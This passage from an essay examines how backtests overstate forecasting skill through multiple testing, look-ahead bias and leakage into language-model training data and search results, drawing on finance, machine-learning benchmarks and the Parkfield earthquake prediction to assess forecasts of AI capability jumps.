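Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, instead convert the Sharpe ratio into a p-value, correct that for the number of tests, and convert it back. If the tests are independent, the correction is

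corrected p = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For example, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years of monthly returns has a p-value of 0.0008. Correcting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of only 0.32, almost 60% lower.

Investors commonly cut backtested Sharpe ratios by half, which Harvey and Liu consider a serious mistake. Their corrections nearly always take off more than 50% when the ratio is below 0.4, and at most 25% when it is above 1. They applied the formula above to three well-known strategies:

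| Strategy | Reported Sharpe ratio | After 10 tests | After 50 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy shares that are cheap relative to earnings | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Buy shares that have recently risen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Bet against shares that swing most with the market | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The correction barely affects the last strategy because its original p-value was less than one in a trillion, which is still tiny after adjusting for a hundred tests. So very strong evidence can survive a long search. A record of ten out of ten is much weaker evidence. Its p-value against coin flipping is about 0.001, and after a little over 50 independent tries the corrected p-value exceeds 5%.

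Harvey and Liu also discuss how strict a correction should be. Strict methods limit the chance of even one false discovery, while more lenient ones limit the share of discoveries that are false. Harvey and Liu recommend a lenient method for investors, who can tolerate a few bad strategies, and mention a space mission as a case for a strict one, because one faulty part could be catastrophic. A company that relies on a single method to rule out an upcoming dangerous capability seems closer to the space mission.

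### Combining the best signals

Forecasters often combine several indicators, which makes it much easier to find a model that fits past data by chance. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, found that when investors test n signals for choosing shares and combine the best k, the resulting bias is almost as large as if they had picked the single best of n^k signals.

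He demonstrated the problem by testing randomly generated signals, which could not predict anything, on real share returns. He measured results with the t-statistic, the number of standard errors by which an average return differs from zero, where about 2 usually counts as significant. Combining five signals with t-statistics of about 1 gave a combined t-statistic above 2 on average. Each signal had performed slightly well by chance, and averaging them preserved those chance gains while cancelling much of the noise.

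The formula n^k is a rough guide to the bias from choosing the best k of n signals. For three signals out of 20, it gives a bias equivalent to picking the single best of 8,000, while Novy-Marx's exact calculation gives 1,250. For five out of 50, the exact calculation gives 900,000. Using every signal still leaves some bias if the investor looked at past returns to decide whether each one means "buy" or "sell".

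Suppose a forecaster looks at 20 possible warning signs of a capability jump, such as chip spending or the number of new research papers, and builds an index from the three that fit best. She would probably say she had considered 20 indicators, but a reader who corrected for only 20 tries would be far too generous. Novy-Marx does not object to combining signals that an investor has good separate reasons to believe in, and recommends judging what each one adds individually.

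### Nobody knows the number of tries

All these corrections require the number of methods people tried, which Bailey and colleagues say researchers almost never report. Harvey and Liu say academics have tested at least 316 factors to explain differences in share returns, but think thousands more may have gone unrecorded. A careful forecaster can log her own tests, but not those of other people whose results influenced her, or the analyses she would have chosen if the data had been different.

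Even a complete log can overstate the number of independent tries, because some methods are nearly the same. Two rules that differ only in whether a jump means 10 points or 11 will usually give the same answers. If the 1,000 methods were really ten different ideas in a hundred near-identical versions each, the chance that at least one got ten out of ten by luck would be about 1%, compared with 62% if all 1,000 were independent. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent tries statistically from how closely the results move together, but this requires the results of all the failed methods.

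Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, offer a way to put an upper limit on the number of models tried without a log of the attempts. They imagine describing a model to an expert who knows the field but, like Rip van Winkle after his twenty-year sleep, has learned nothing since the test data came out. The description can leave out anything this expert would have done anyway. If the remaining choices take b bits to describe, the description can single out one of at most 2^b alternatives.

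With only ten yes-or-no cases, this sets a strict limit. Suppose a forecaster chose from eight benchmarks, four definitions of a jump, eight thresholds and four starting dates, and the expert would have had no preference among them. She had 1,024 possible versions, so specifying the one she chose takes ten bits. Listing the ten correct answers also takes ten bits, so her perfect score is no evidence that the rule captures anything beyond those answers. It is harder to decide what the expert would have taken for granted.

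Testing a model on new data avoids the need to count how many models were tried. Bailey and colleagues cite Leinweber and Sisk as a rare good example. They presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data.

### The evidence from machine learning

If repeated testing were always so damaging, we would expect machine learning scores to be badly inflated, because researchers compare thousands of models on the same few test sets and often adjust a model after seeing its score. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), someone who sees each score before designing the next model can, in theory, inflate accuracy by an amount that grows like √(i/N), where i is the number of models tried and N is the size of the test set. One way to do this is to submit random guesses, keep those that score above average, and combine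 them by majority vote, which is similar to what Novy-Marx did with random signals.

In practice, researchers have found much less harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after almost a decade of heavy use, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, a drop that could be mistaken for overfitting.

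However, the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. If reuse of the old test set had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because they had the most opportunity to adapt to it, but they tended to lose less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older type of model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of the new images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

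Also in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the contest and can adjust their models in response, but their scores on the private part decide the winner. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that contestants had overfitted to the public part. Some contests had tens of thousands of entries, yet the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point of accuracy, even among top entries.

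*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation, that many models make similar predictions and so count as fewer separate tries. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) offers another by showing that a test set is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers, because lucky guesses are rarer.

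*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no harm from over-tuning in about 60% of automated searches for a model's best settings, and some harm in the rest. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test set. Still, the large drop in performance that theory allows has mostly not appeared.

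### Why a handful of rare events is different

The similarity of models is one reason for optimism that does apply to forecasts of AI progress. Many forecasters extend the same trends in similar ways, so a thousand of their methods might amount to a few dozen independent tries.

The size of the test set matters more. Suppose researchers fix 1,000 models in advance and score them all on 10,000 independent images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees at least a 95% probability that every score is within 2.3 percentage points of the model's true accuracy. With ten cases, that margin grows to 73 points. Adjusting methods after seeing the scores widens both margins, but ten cases offer almost no protection even without such adjustments.

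The exceptions on Kaggle fit this explanation. Among 34 contests scored on accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues found five with unusually large gaps between public and private scores. In one, the organisers hadn't divided the data properly. Three others had very small test sets, including one with only 90 public cases. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from just seven people, so it had far fewer independent cases than recordings. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against this kind of overfitting.

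A question about capability jumps also has only two answers, where ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so lucky guesses are much more common.

A forecaster also needs different information from someone choosing an image-recognition model. Recht and colleagues found that an old test set could still be used to tell which models were better, even though their accuracy on new images was more than 10 points lower. That is enough for choosing a model, but somebody deciding whether to rely on a forecast of "no jump" needs to know how often the method is wrong, which she can't learn from the fact that it beat 999 others.

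Finally, Kaggle contestants couldn't see the correct answers for the test set, and the organisers held part of it in reserve to catch anyone who had overfitted. A forecaster with only ten past models can hardly set any aside, and she probably remembers what happened with all of them.

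## What changes when the forecaster already knows the outcomes?

A forecaster who remembers how ten past AI models turned out can't test her method on them as if she didn't know the results. Her knowledge can influence which variables she uses, how she defines a jump, where she gets her data and which cases she includes. Any of these choices can cause look-ahead bias, the error of using information in a backtest that nobody had at the date of the simulated forecast.

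### How outcomes leak into a backtest

The most familiar way known outcomes can influence a backtest is that researchers choose variables because they fit. *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Inoue and Kilian, 2002) gives the example of a researcher who tries to predict share returns from two ratios, earnings to price and dividends to price, and reports only the one that seems to work. The same selection can happen without any one researcher intending it if journals publish only significant results.

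A forecaster can also define the event after seeing the data. Suppose four successive models gained 4, 6, 12 and 19 points on a benchmark, and her method raised an alarm only for the last. If a jump means a gain of more than 10 points, her method missed one, but raising the threshold to 15 makes her record spotless. Both thresholds are reasonable, so a reader who saw only the second would have no reason to be suspicious.

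Later revisions to the data are harder to notice. In 2002, the energy company Enron drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998–2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*). A trading rule tested on the revised figures might avoid Enron's shares in 2000, but no investor could have followed it at the time. Backtests of AI capability forecasts would have the same problem if a benchmark's owners removed faulty questions and rescored old models.

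Failed cases also tend to drop out of the record. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that closes in early 2025. In 2024, someone could sensibly have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. Someone who writes test questions from later news reports is unlikely to include this one, because journalists have stopped covering the company. Similarly, a list of released AI models leaves out models that developers abandoned because they were disappointing, so a method that always predicts improvement will look better on that list than it should.

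### Why held-out data can't erase memory

Held-out data hides the outcomes from the fitting procedure, but not from an analyst who lived through the period. Suppose she holds out ten past models, remembers what happened with six of them, and discards any method that gets any of those six wrong. Only the other four still test the method she keeps. If it gets those four right, her published score is ten out of ten, but four correct answers favour a 95%-accurate method over coin flipping by only about 13 to 1, compared with 613 to 1 for ten. The lower bound on the method's hit rate falls from 74% to 47%.

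Even a vague memory that progress sped up in those years can influence the type of curve she chooses.

### The dispute over simulated out-of-sample tests

Economists have argued for decades about how much protection held-out data gives. In a simulated out-of-sample test, a researcher pretends to be forecasting in the past:

1. She fits her model to the first part of the data, say the first 50 months.
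2. She predicts month 51 and records the error.
3. She adds month 51 to the data, fits the model again and predicts month 52.
4. She continues to the end, then compares her errors with those of a simpler model.

The alternative is a full-sample test, in which the researcher fits both models to all the data at once and checks whether the larger one fits better by more than chance would explain.

Inoue and Kilian argued that many economists are wrong to distrust a relationship that passes a full-sample test but fails a simulated out-of-sample test. A researcher who sees how her model did in the simulation can try another predictor before publishing, so a search can spoil either kind of test. If she corrects for the search, both kinds have the right rate of false positives, at least in large samples.

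Full-sample tests and step-by-step tests differ in power, the chance of detecting a relationship that really exists. A step-by-step test splits the data, so a real relationship can fail it simply because too little data is left. When Inoue and Kilian compared the two on simulated data without a search among predictors, the full-sample tests had more power in every setting they tried. When they added a second, useless predictor to choose from, the full-sample test still always did better if theory had specified the direction of the effect, but the step-by-step test sometimes did better if it had not.

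The 1995 Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold co-invented, checks whether the difference in accuracy between two sets of forecasts is larger than luck would explain. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold complained that economists were using the test to compare models, when he had designed it to compare forecasts. He thought full-sample methods were simpler and more compelling for comparing models, but he allowed that simulated forecasting tests might be harder to trick by searching through many models.

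In *Comment*, their reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) calculated how much harder it is for a bad model to look good in a simulated test than on the data used to fit it. Fitting k useless predictors lowers the total squared error on the original data by an average of k times the error variance, and raises it by the same average amount on new data. A bad model therefore starts the simulated test with extra expected error, and a researcher searching through models has to find one lucky enough to offset it.

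In their simulations with 50 observations, a single model with four useless predictors had a 5% chance of passing the full-sample test. To have the same chance of passing the out-of-sample version, a researcher had to try all 4,845 ways of choosing four predictors from 20. But Hansen and Timmermann also warned that researchers can search for a convenient date at which to split the data. They had found earlier that this can more than quadruple a 5% false positive rate.

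Inoue and Kilian have the better case when the aim is to establish whether a relationship exists and the extent of the search is known. This matters for rare events, because a forecaster with two jumps in her data who sets one aside has only one left to learn from. Hansen and Timmermann are right that a simulation can show how a method would have performed as conditions changed, and gives some protection when nobody recorded the search.

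But that protection depends on the handicap, which a forecaster who works from memory can avoid. She might adopt the rule "expect a jump whenever training compute grows tenfold" because it matches what she remembers. She doesn't have to estimate any part of the rule from the early data, so it is at no disadvantage when she tests it on the later data.

### Does it matter which came first, the theory or the evidence?

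Philosophers have a more general version of this dispute, over whether evidence should count for less if it was used to build the theory it supports. They say a theory "accommodates" evidence that was used to build it and "predicts" evidence that wasn't.

Patrick Maher's thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), is a strong argument that matching outcomes you already know should count for less than predicting them. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts heads for the next one. Another predicts all 100 flips in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about flip 100. Her success is strong evidence that she has a reliable method, because the chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is 1 in 2^99.

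Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people's forecasts for the next flip then seem about equally good. Anyone can see the pattern, so it hardly matters which of them saw the results before forecasting.

Evidence can support a theory built to fit it. Some philosophers have gone further than Maher and denied this, but Deborah Mayo gives the counterexample of a teacher who calculates her class's average test score from the students' scores. The teacher builds her claim about the average entirely from those scores, and they could hardly support it better.

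The economist John Maynard Keynes argued that only the content of the theory and the evidence matters, not which came first. He called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason makes the theory more credible, so a pure guess gains nothing from being made early.

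In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest a way to reconcile these views: accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. In their example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Real data contains random errors, so Annie may have fitted her theory to the errors as well as the pattern. Penny can't have fitted her theory to errors in data she hadn't seen, and her accurate predictions suggest that she didn't overfit the earlier data either.

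If both theories are open to inspection, a reader may be able to check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

score = ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score means better expected accuracy on new data. Suppose Annie's model has eight parameters and a log probability of −50, while Penny's has three and −53. Annie's model fits the data better, but it scores −58 and Penny's scores −56. Once a reader knows these scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. If the reader can't see the models or how they were built, Penny's successful predictions are a reason to expect her model to have the higher score.

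So Keynes's view works well for a simple formula that people can inspect. Take the three hypothetical training runs from earlier, with losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43. A power law has two adjustable numbers, and the first two runs fix both, so the perfect fit to those runs is no evidence that a power law is the right kind of curve. The third run does support a power law, even if the analyst already knew the result, provided she would have chosen a power law without knowing it.

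Hitchcock and Sober's worry about overfitting applies to most rules for predicting capability jumps. The forecaster can choose among benchmarks, thresholds and starting dates, but Akaike's penalty is based on k, the number of parameters she fitted. Because k leaves out those choices, it will be too small. A reader who can't reconstruct them has good reason to ask whether she made them before or after she knew the outcomes.

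### Language models that may have seen the answers

Researchers can measure how much knowing the outcomes inflates a language model's backtest, because they can train a model on text that stops at a chosen date. They have no comparable way to produce a copy of a human forecaster without knowledge of the last two years.

In July 2020, newspapers reported that the US government would lend Kodak money to make drug ingredients, and the company's shares soared. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses this case to show how a model can learn news and its consequence together. If someone later asks the model how the shares will react to the loan, it may just repeat what happened.

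*DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before each test year with models also trained on later text. Each model chose shares using news headlines. With later text, the Sharpe ratio rose from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another, but a third family of models showed no such gain.

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) trained two copies of a language model on almost the same documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's had them removed. One document per question that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063.

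Even a partial memory can distort the score. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaky forecast as a mixture:

P = (1 − w) · honest forecast + w · outcome

If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome (1 or 0), the Brier score falls to (1 − w)² times its value without the leak. For example, if a model would have given a 20% chance to something that happened, its Brier score without the leak would be 0.64. A leak with w = 0.5 moves the forecast to 60% and cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.16.

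The formula also implies that leaks help most on surprising outcomes, where a forecast without the leak would have been badly wrong. In the experiment, 64 documents improved the score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest. Capability jumps are surprises of this kind, so a leaky backtest could exaggerate a model's skill most on the events people want to forecast.

Leaks are hard to detect from scores alone. The usual check is whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, by up to 0.061. They couldn't have memorised the answers, but they had more information about the world near their cutoffs.

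A better check is to look for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, because general knowledge should go out of date gradually. When Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made in real time, they found a drop of 0.078. Comparing it with other companies' models gave an estimate of 0.034, which was not statistically significant. They found no significant drop for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6 or GPT-5.4, but the test could easily have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05.

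A model won't necessarily use relevant text from its training data. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether particular scientific advances would happen. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time for advances after its cutoff and about 50% for those before it. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. A model that had memorised many of the answers should have done much better on the earlier advances.

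Telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date doesn't reliably keep that information out of its forecasts. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably identify the dates of the information they learned.

### Leaks through search engines and test questions

Many forecasting systems also search the web, and researchers running backtests often rely on a search engine's date filter to hide pages published after the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved questions. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page that passed the filter revealed the answer.

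One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's filter let through a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners kept adding launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article that didn't reveal the answer itself but had a link beside it to news of a December 2023 launch.

These leaks had a large effect. El Lahib and colleagues gave a language model 93 yes-or-no questions whose answers the search had revealed. Its Brier score was 0.108 with pages that strongly leaked the answer and 0.242 with only leak-free pages, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. In an extreme case from *LEAF* (2026), one article published after the forecast date raised a model's forecast from 0% to 92%.

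The clean pages barely helped in that experiment, but El Lahib and colleagues tested only one model, on questions they had picked because the answers had leaked. Searching can be useful without leaks. When *Hindcast* (2026) tested nine openly available models without access to later information, searching improved the Brier scores of eight.

A forecaster can sometimes infer the answers from which questions were chosen. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question could already be scored in 2025, the answer had to be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another dataset were trivial for similar reasons. In a third dataset, generated from news reports, even weak classifiers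 could use shortcuts to get over 80% of the yes-or-no answers right.

### What preregistration can fix

A forecaster can block many of these leaks by preregistering her forecast, which means publishing her method and scoring rules before the outcomes exist. A public archive can time-stamp the document to prove when she wrote it. To keep the forecast private at first, she can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that lets others check later that she hasn't changed it.

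A forecaster might define a capability jump as a gain of more than 10 points on a named benchmark and commit to using the scores as first published. She could also list the companies whose models she will count and say what she will do if one of them cancels a release. Readers would then notice if she changed her variables or threshold, used revised scores, or dropped awkward cases.

Preregistration also lets readers see justified changes to an analysis. Zhang and Stadie's figure of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 came from the analysis they had specified in advance. They later restricted the comparison to forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead and got 0.108. They recorded this as a deviation from the plan, so readers know to treat the second figure with more caution.

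Preregistering a backtest achieves much less than preregistering a forecast of future events, since the outcomes already exist. It stops the analyst from changing her method after she sees the score, but she may have designed the method around what she remembers. She could reduce this problem by testing the method on obscure benchmarks whose results she has never seen.

Even a forecast made before the outcome is known can mislead if it is one of many and people see only the successes, as with the investment manager's emails. An archive therefore needs to show how many forecasts each person registered.

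A forecaster can also get a high score by gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a contest with many questions about US politics that all depend on an election that could go either way. Someone who picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate will win has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and may well beat an honest forecaster who gave sensible probabilities. Forecasts about AI could depend just as heavily on one uncertainty, such as whether companies keep scaling up training runs.

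Dellsén (2021) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that data is less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if the theory came afterwards. Publicly predicting a jump likewise gives a forecaster a reason to interpret a borderline result as one, so somebody else should decide whether the jump happened.

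## What happened when methods with strong backtests met the future?

The best way to find out how much backtests overstate performance is to follow many methods from their backtests into real use. This is possible in finance, where banks and investors have used thousands of backtested strategies and recorded their returns every day.

### Trading strategies after launch

Quantopian was a website where the public wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past share prices. In 2016, Thomas Wiecki and colleagues at the company compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later results. Backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios, so choosing the algorithms with the best backtests would have been little better than choosing at random. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later results tended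 to fall short of its backtest, as we would expect from overfitting.

The backtests did contain some useful information. The volatility of an algorithm's returns and the size of its worst loss predicted later results better than its Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variation in later results.

Professionals have the same problem. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, followed 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. Each strategy trades by fixed rules, such as buying currencies with high interest rates. They started from a database of about 3,000 strategies and kept those with enough data (*Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments*, 2017). The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years.

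LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* compares the Sharpe ratios of 215 strategies in backtests and live. The median fall was 73%, and the median ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. Only 18 strategies did at least as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had negative ratios. In a comparison of only the three years before launch with the three years after, the median fall was 62%.

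Overfitting probably caused part of this drop. The most complex strategies, with many trading rules and adjustable numbers, lost about 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. But Harvey and Liu's corrections for the number of tests reduce the ratio by at most 25% when the backtested ratio is above 1, and the typical strategy here lost nearly three times as much. Either the banks had tried far more versions than those corrections allow for, or something besides overfitting also lowered the ratios.

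Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied a much larger sample of 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data. He scaled every strategy to the same volatility to make their returns comparable. The average return fell from 4.1% a year in the last twelve months of the backtest to 1.0% in the first twelve months of live trading.

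He then compared each strategy with others of the same kind. Good backtests mostly reflected conditions that had favoured the whole group before launch, and barely predicted which strategies would beat their peers afterwards. Performance also declined more for strategies launched after an unusually good run for their group. The fifth launched in the best conditions declined by more than four percentage points more than the fifth launched in the worst.

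A forecasting method for AI could look good for the same reason. Several ways of extending a trend will probably all do well if a forecaster tests them on years of steady progress, and their high scores will be due more to that steadiness than to the methods.

### Published predictors of share returns

Academic researchers also publish characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as a low price relative to earnings. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares it ranked highest and betting against the fifth it ranked lowest.

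They separated three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between the end of its data and its publication, which averaged nearly five years, and the years after publication. Overfitting should already reduce returns during the gap, because the original study didn't use that data. Investors who learn about the predictor from the published paper can reduce returns only after publication, by buying the recommended shares and pushing up the price.

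Returns were 26% lower between the end of each original study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication, than in the original studies. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting and similar biases, since some investors may have traded on early drafts. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors reacting to publication. As evidence, they found that trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and that returns fell further for predictors that were cheaper to exploit.

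These figures may not apply outside investing, because they partly reflect investors' reactions. An earthquake fault doesn't respond to a published forecast. AI developers might, but their response wouldn't necessarily make the forecast less accurate.

*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion about published research. It examined 153 predictors, or factors, in 93 countries and found that 82.4% replicated. Kelly and Pedersen work at universities and at AQR, an investment firm.

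An earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang found a replication rate of 35%. Jensen and colleagues got 55.6% with a longer sample, additional factors and different ways of building the portfolios. Leaving out factors that the original studies had not found significant raised this to 61.3%. The rate reached 82.4% when they measured alpha, the return after accounting for a factor's exposure to the overall market. A standard correction for testing many factors lowered it to 75.6%, but their statistical model, which uses evidence about similar factors to assess each one, brought it back to 82.4%.

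A factor counts as replicated here if its alpha is clearly above zero, even if it is smaller than the original study reported. The main US test also includes the years the original researchers used. In the years after the original samples, average alpha fell from 0.49% a month to 0.26%, a drop of 47%. Even so, 83.3% of the US factors that were significant in the original studies had positive returns in those later years.

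So the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most published predictors had some real predictive power, but the original studies usually overstated how much.

| Study | Methods followed | In the backtest or original study | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suhonen and colleagues | 215 bank strategies | Median Sharpe ratio 1.20 | 0.31 |
| Liu | 1,726 strategies from banks and asset managers | Return of 4.1% a year | 1.0% in the first year |
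| McLean and Pontiff | 97 published predictors | Return of 0.58% a month | 26% lower before publication, 58% lower after |
| Jensen and colleagues | Published US factors | Alpha of 0.49% a month | 0.26% |

Some decline is normal even without overfitting or a change in conditions. A high score usually owes something to luck, so a sensible forecaster expects a lower one next time. Jensen and colleagues start from the assumption that a factor's true alpha is probably close to zero, and calculate what share of the measured alpha to expect in future:

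share = 1/(1 + σ²/(T·τ²))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the factor's monthly returns, T is the number of months of data, and τ measures how much true alphas differ between factors. With their estimates, a factor should keep 20% of its measured alpha with one year of data, about 71% with ten years, and about 90% with 35 years. The actual decline was larger than the formula predicts for such long records. Jensen and colleagues think this may be because researchers had overfitted the strongest factors or investors had traded away those factors' profits.

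### The Parkfield earthquake

These studies measure typical declines across many methods that make frequent, small bets. Forecasts of rare events are harder to study in groups, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. Bakun and Lindh of the US Geological Survey (USGS) used this record to forecast the next one in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985). Theirs was the first earthquake prediction that the country's national evaluation council approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993).

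The 1934 earthquake didn't fit the pattern, because it came about ten years early. Bakun and Lindh left it out and fitted a straight line to the other five:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7·i

where i is the earthquake's number in the sequence.

| Earthquake | Actual year | Year given by the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1857 | 1858 |
| 2 | 1881 | 1880 |
| 3 | 1901 | 1901 |
| 4 | 1922 | 1923 |
| 5 (left out) | 1934 | 1945 |
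| 6 | 1966 | 1966 |
| 7 (forecast) | 2004 | 1988 |

The line came within two years of all five dates it was fitted to. Bakun and Lindh calculated a 95% range of 5.2 years either side of the start of 1988, and concluded that the next earthquake should happen before 1993.

They had a physical reason for leaving out the 1934 earthquake. In their model, the slow movement of the Earth's plates adds stress to the fault at a constant rate, and the fault breaks when the stress reaches a fixed limit. A smaller earthquake nearby can set off the main one early, as they thought had happened in 1934, but the main one can never come late. The recorded earthquakes were also very similar. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes began in the same place and had the same magnitude, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock.

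Bakun and Lindh left out one earthquake, which made their forecast look far more precise. Fitting the same kind of line to all six dates gives a forecast of 1983, with a 95% range of about 17 years either side. Their range was less than a third as wide.

Scientists installed instruments throughout the area around Parkfield, California, and waited for the earthquake they expected. In October 1992, a moderate earthquake triggered a public warning of a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours, but none followed in that time (Roeloffs and Langbein, 1994, *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California*). The forecast period then ended without the expected earthquake.

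The Parkfield earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 38 years after the previous one. Even the wider range based on all six earthquakes would have ended around 2000. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) reported no obvious warning signs beforehand, despite the dense network of instruments.

The official review, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, had appeared ten years earlier. The reviewers concluded that the model was too simple and that adopting it had let the forecasters ignore the 1934 earthquake. The 95% range allowed for scatter around the line, but not for the chance that the line was the wrong model. The reviewers thought the forecast should have included a probability that the model's assumptions were correct.

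The official Parkfield forecast did worse than a simple model in which earthquakes happen there at random, once every 22 years on average. The random model gives about a 71% chance of no earthquake between the forecast's publication in August 1985 and the end of 1992, while the official forecast gave only 5%. No earthquake came in that period, which favours the random model by about 14 to 1.

Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, go further and deny that the 2004 earthquake was a late success. They argue that it differed in character from the one forecast, and that a simple model without the special Parkfield pattern would have led us to expect something like it. They also argue that supporters of the pattern relied on selected data. That selection could have happened without anyone manipulating the record. California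 has many stretches of fault, and scientists chose Parkfield because its earthquakes were unusually regular. When the most regular of many short sequences is chosen, some of its regularity is often due to chance.

The reviewers' own forecast fit the outcome better. They reported that estimates made after the deadline mostly put the chance of an earthquake at around 10% per year, so an earthquake in the twelfth year was not surprising.

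### Reverse tracing of precursors

In the early 2000s, the Russian seismologist Vladimir Keilis-Borok and his colleagues tried to forecast earthquakes months ahead using a method they called reverse tracing of precursors. A computer searches for a chain of small earthquakes that are unusually close together in time and space. It then checks the previous few years in the same area for patterns that came before earlier large earthquakes, such as a rise in activity. If it finds enough of these patterns, it raises an alarm, which typically lasts nine months.

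The team claimed two early successes, an earthquake off Hokkaido in Japan in September 2003 and one at San Simeon in California that December. Its next alarm, which news organisations reported widely, was for an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.4 in part of southern California by 5 September 2004, but none occurred.

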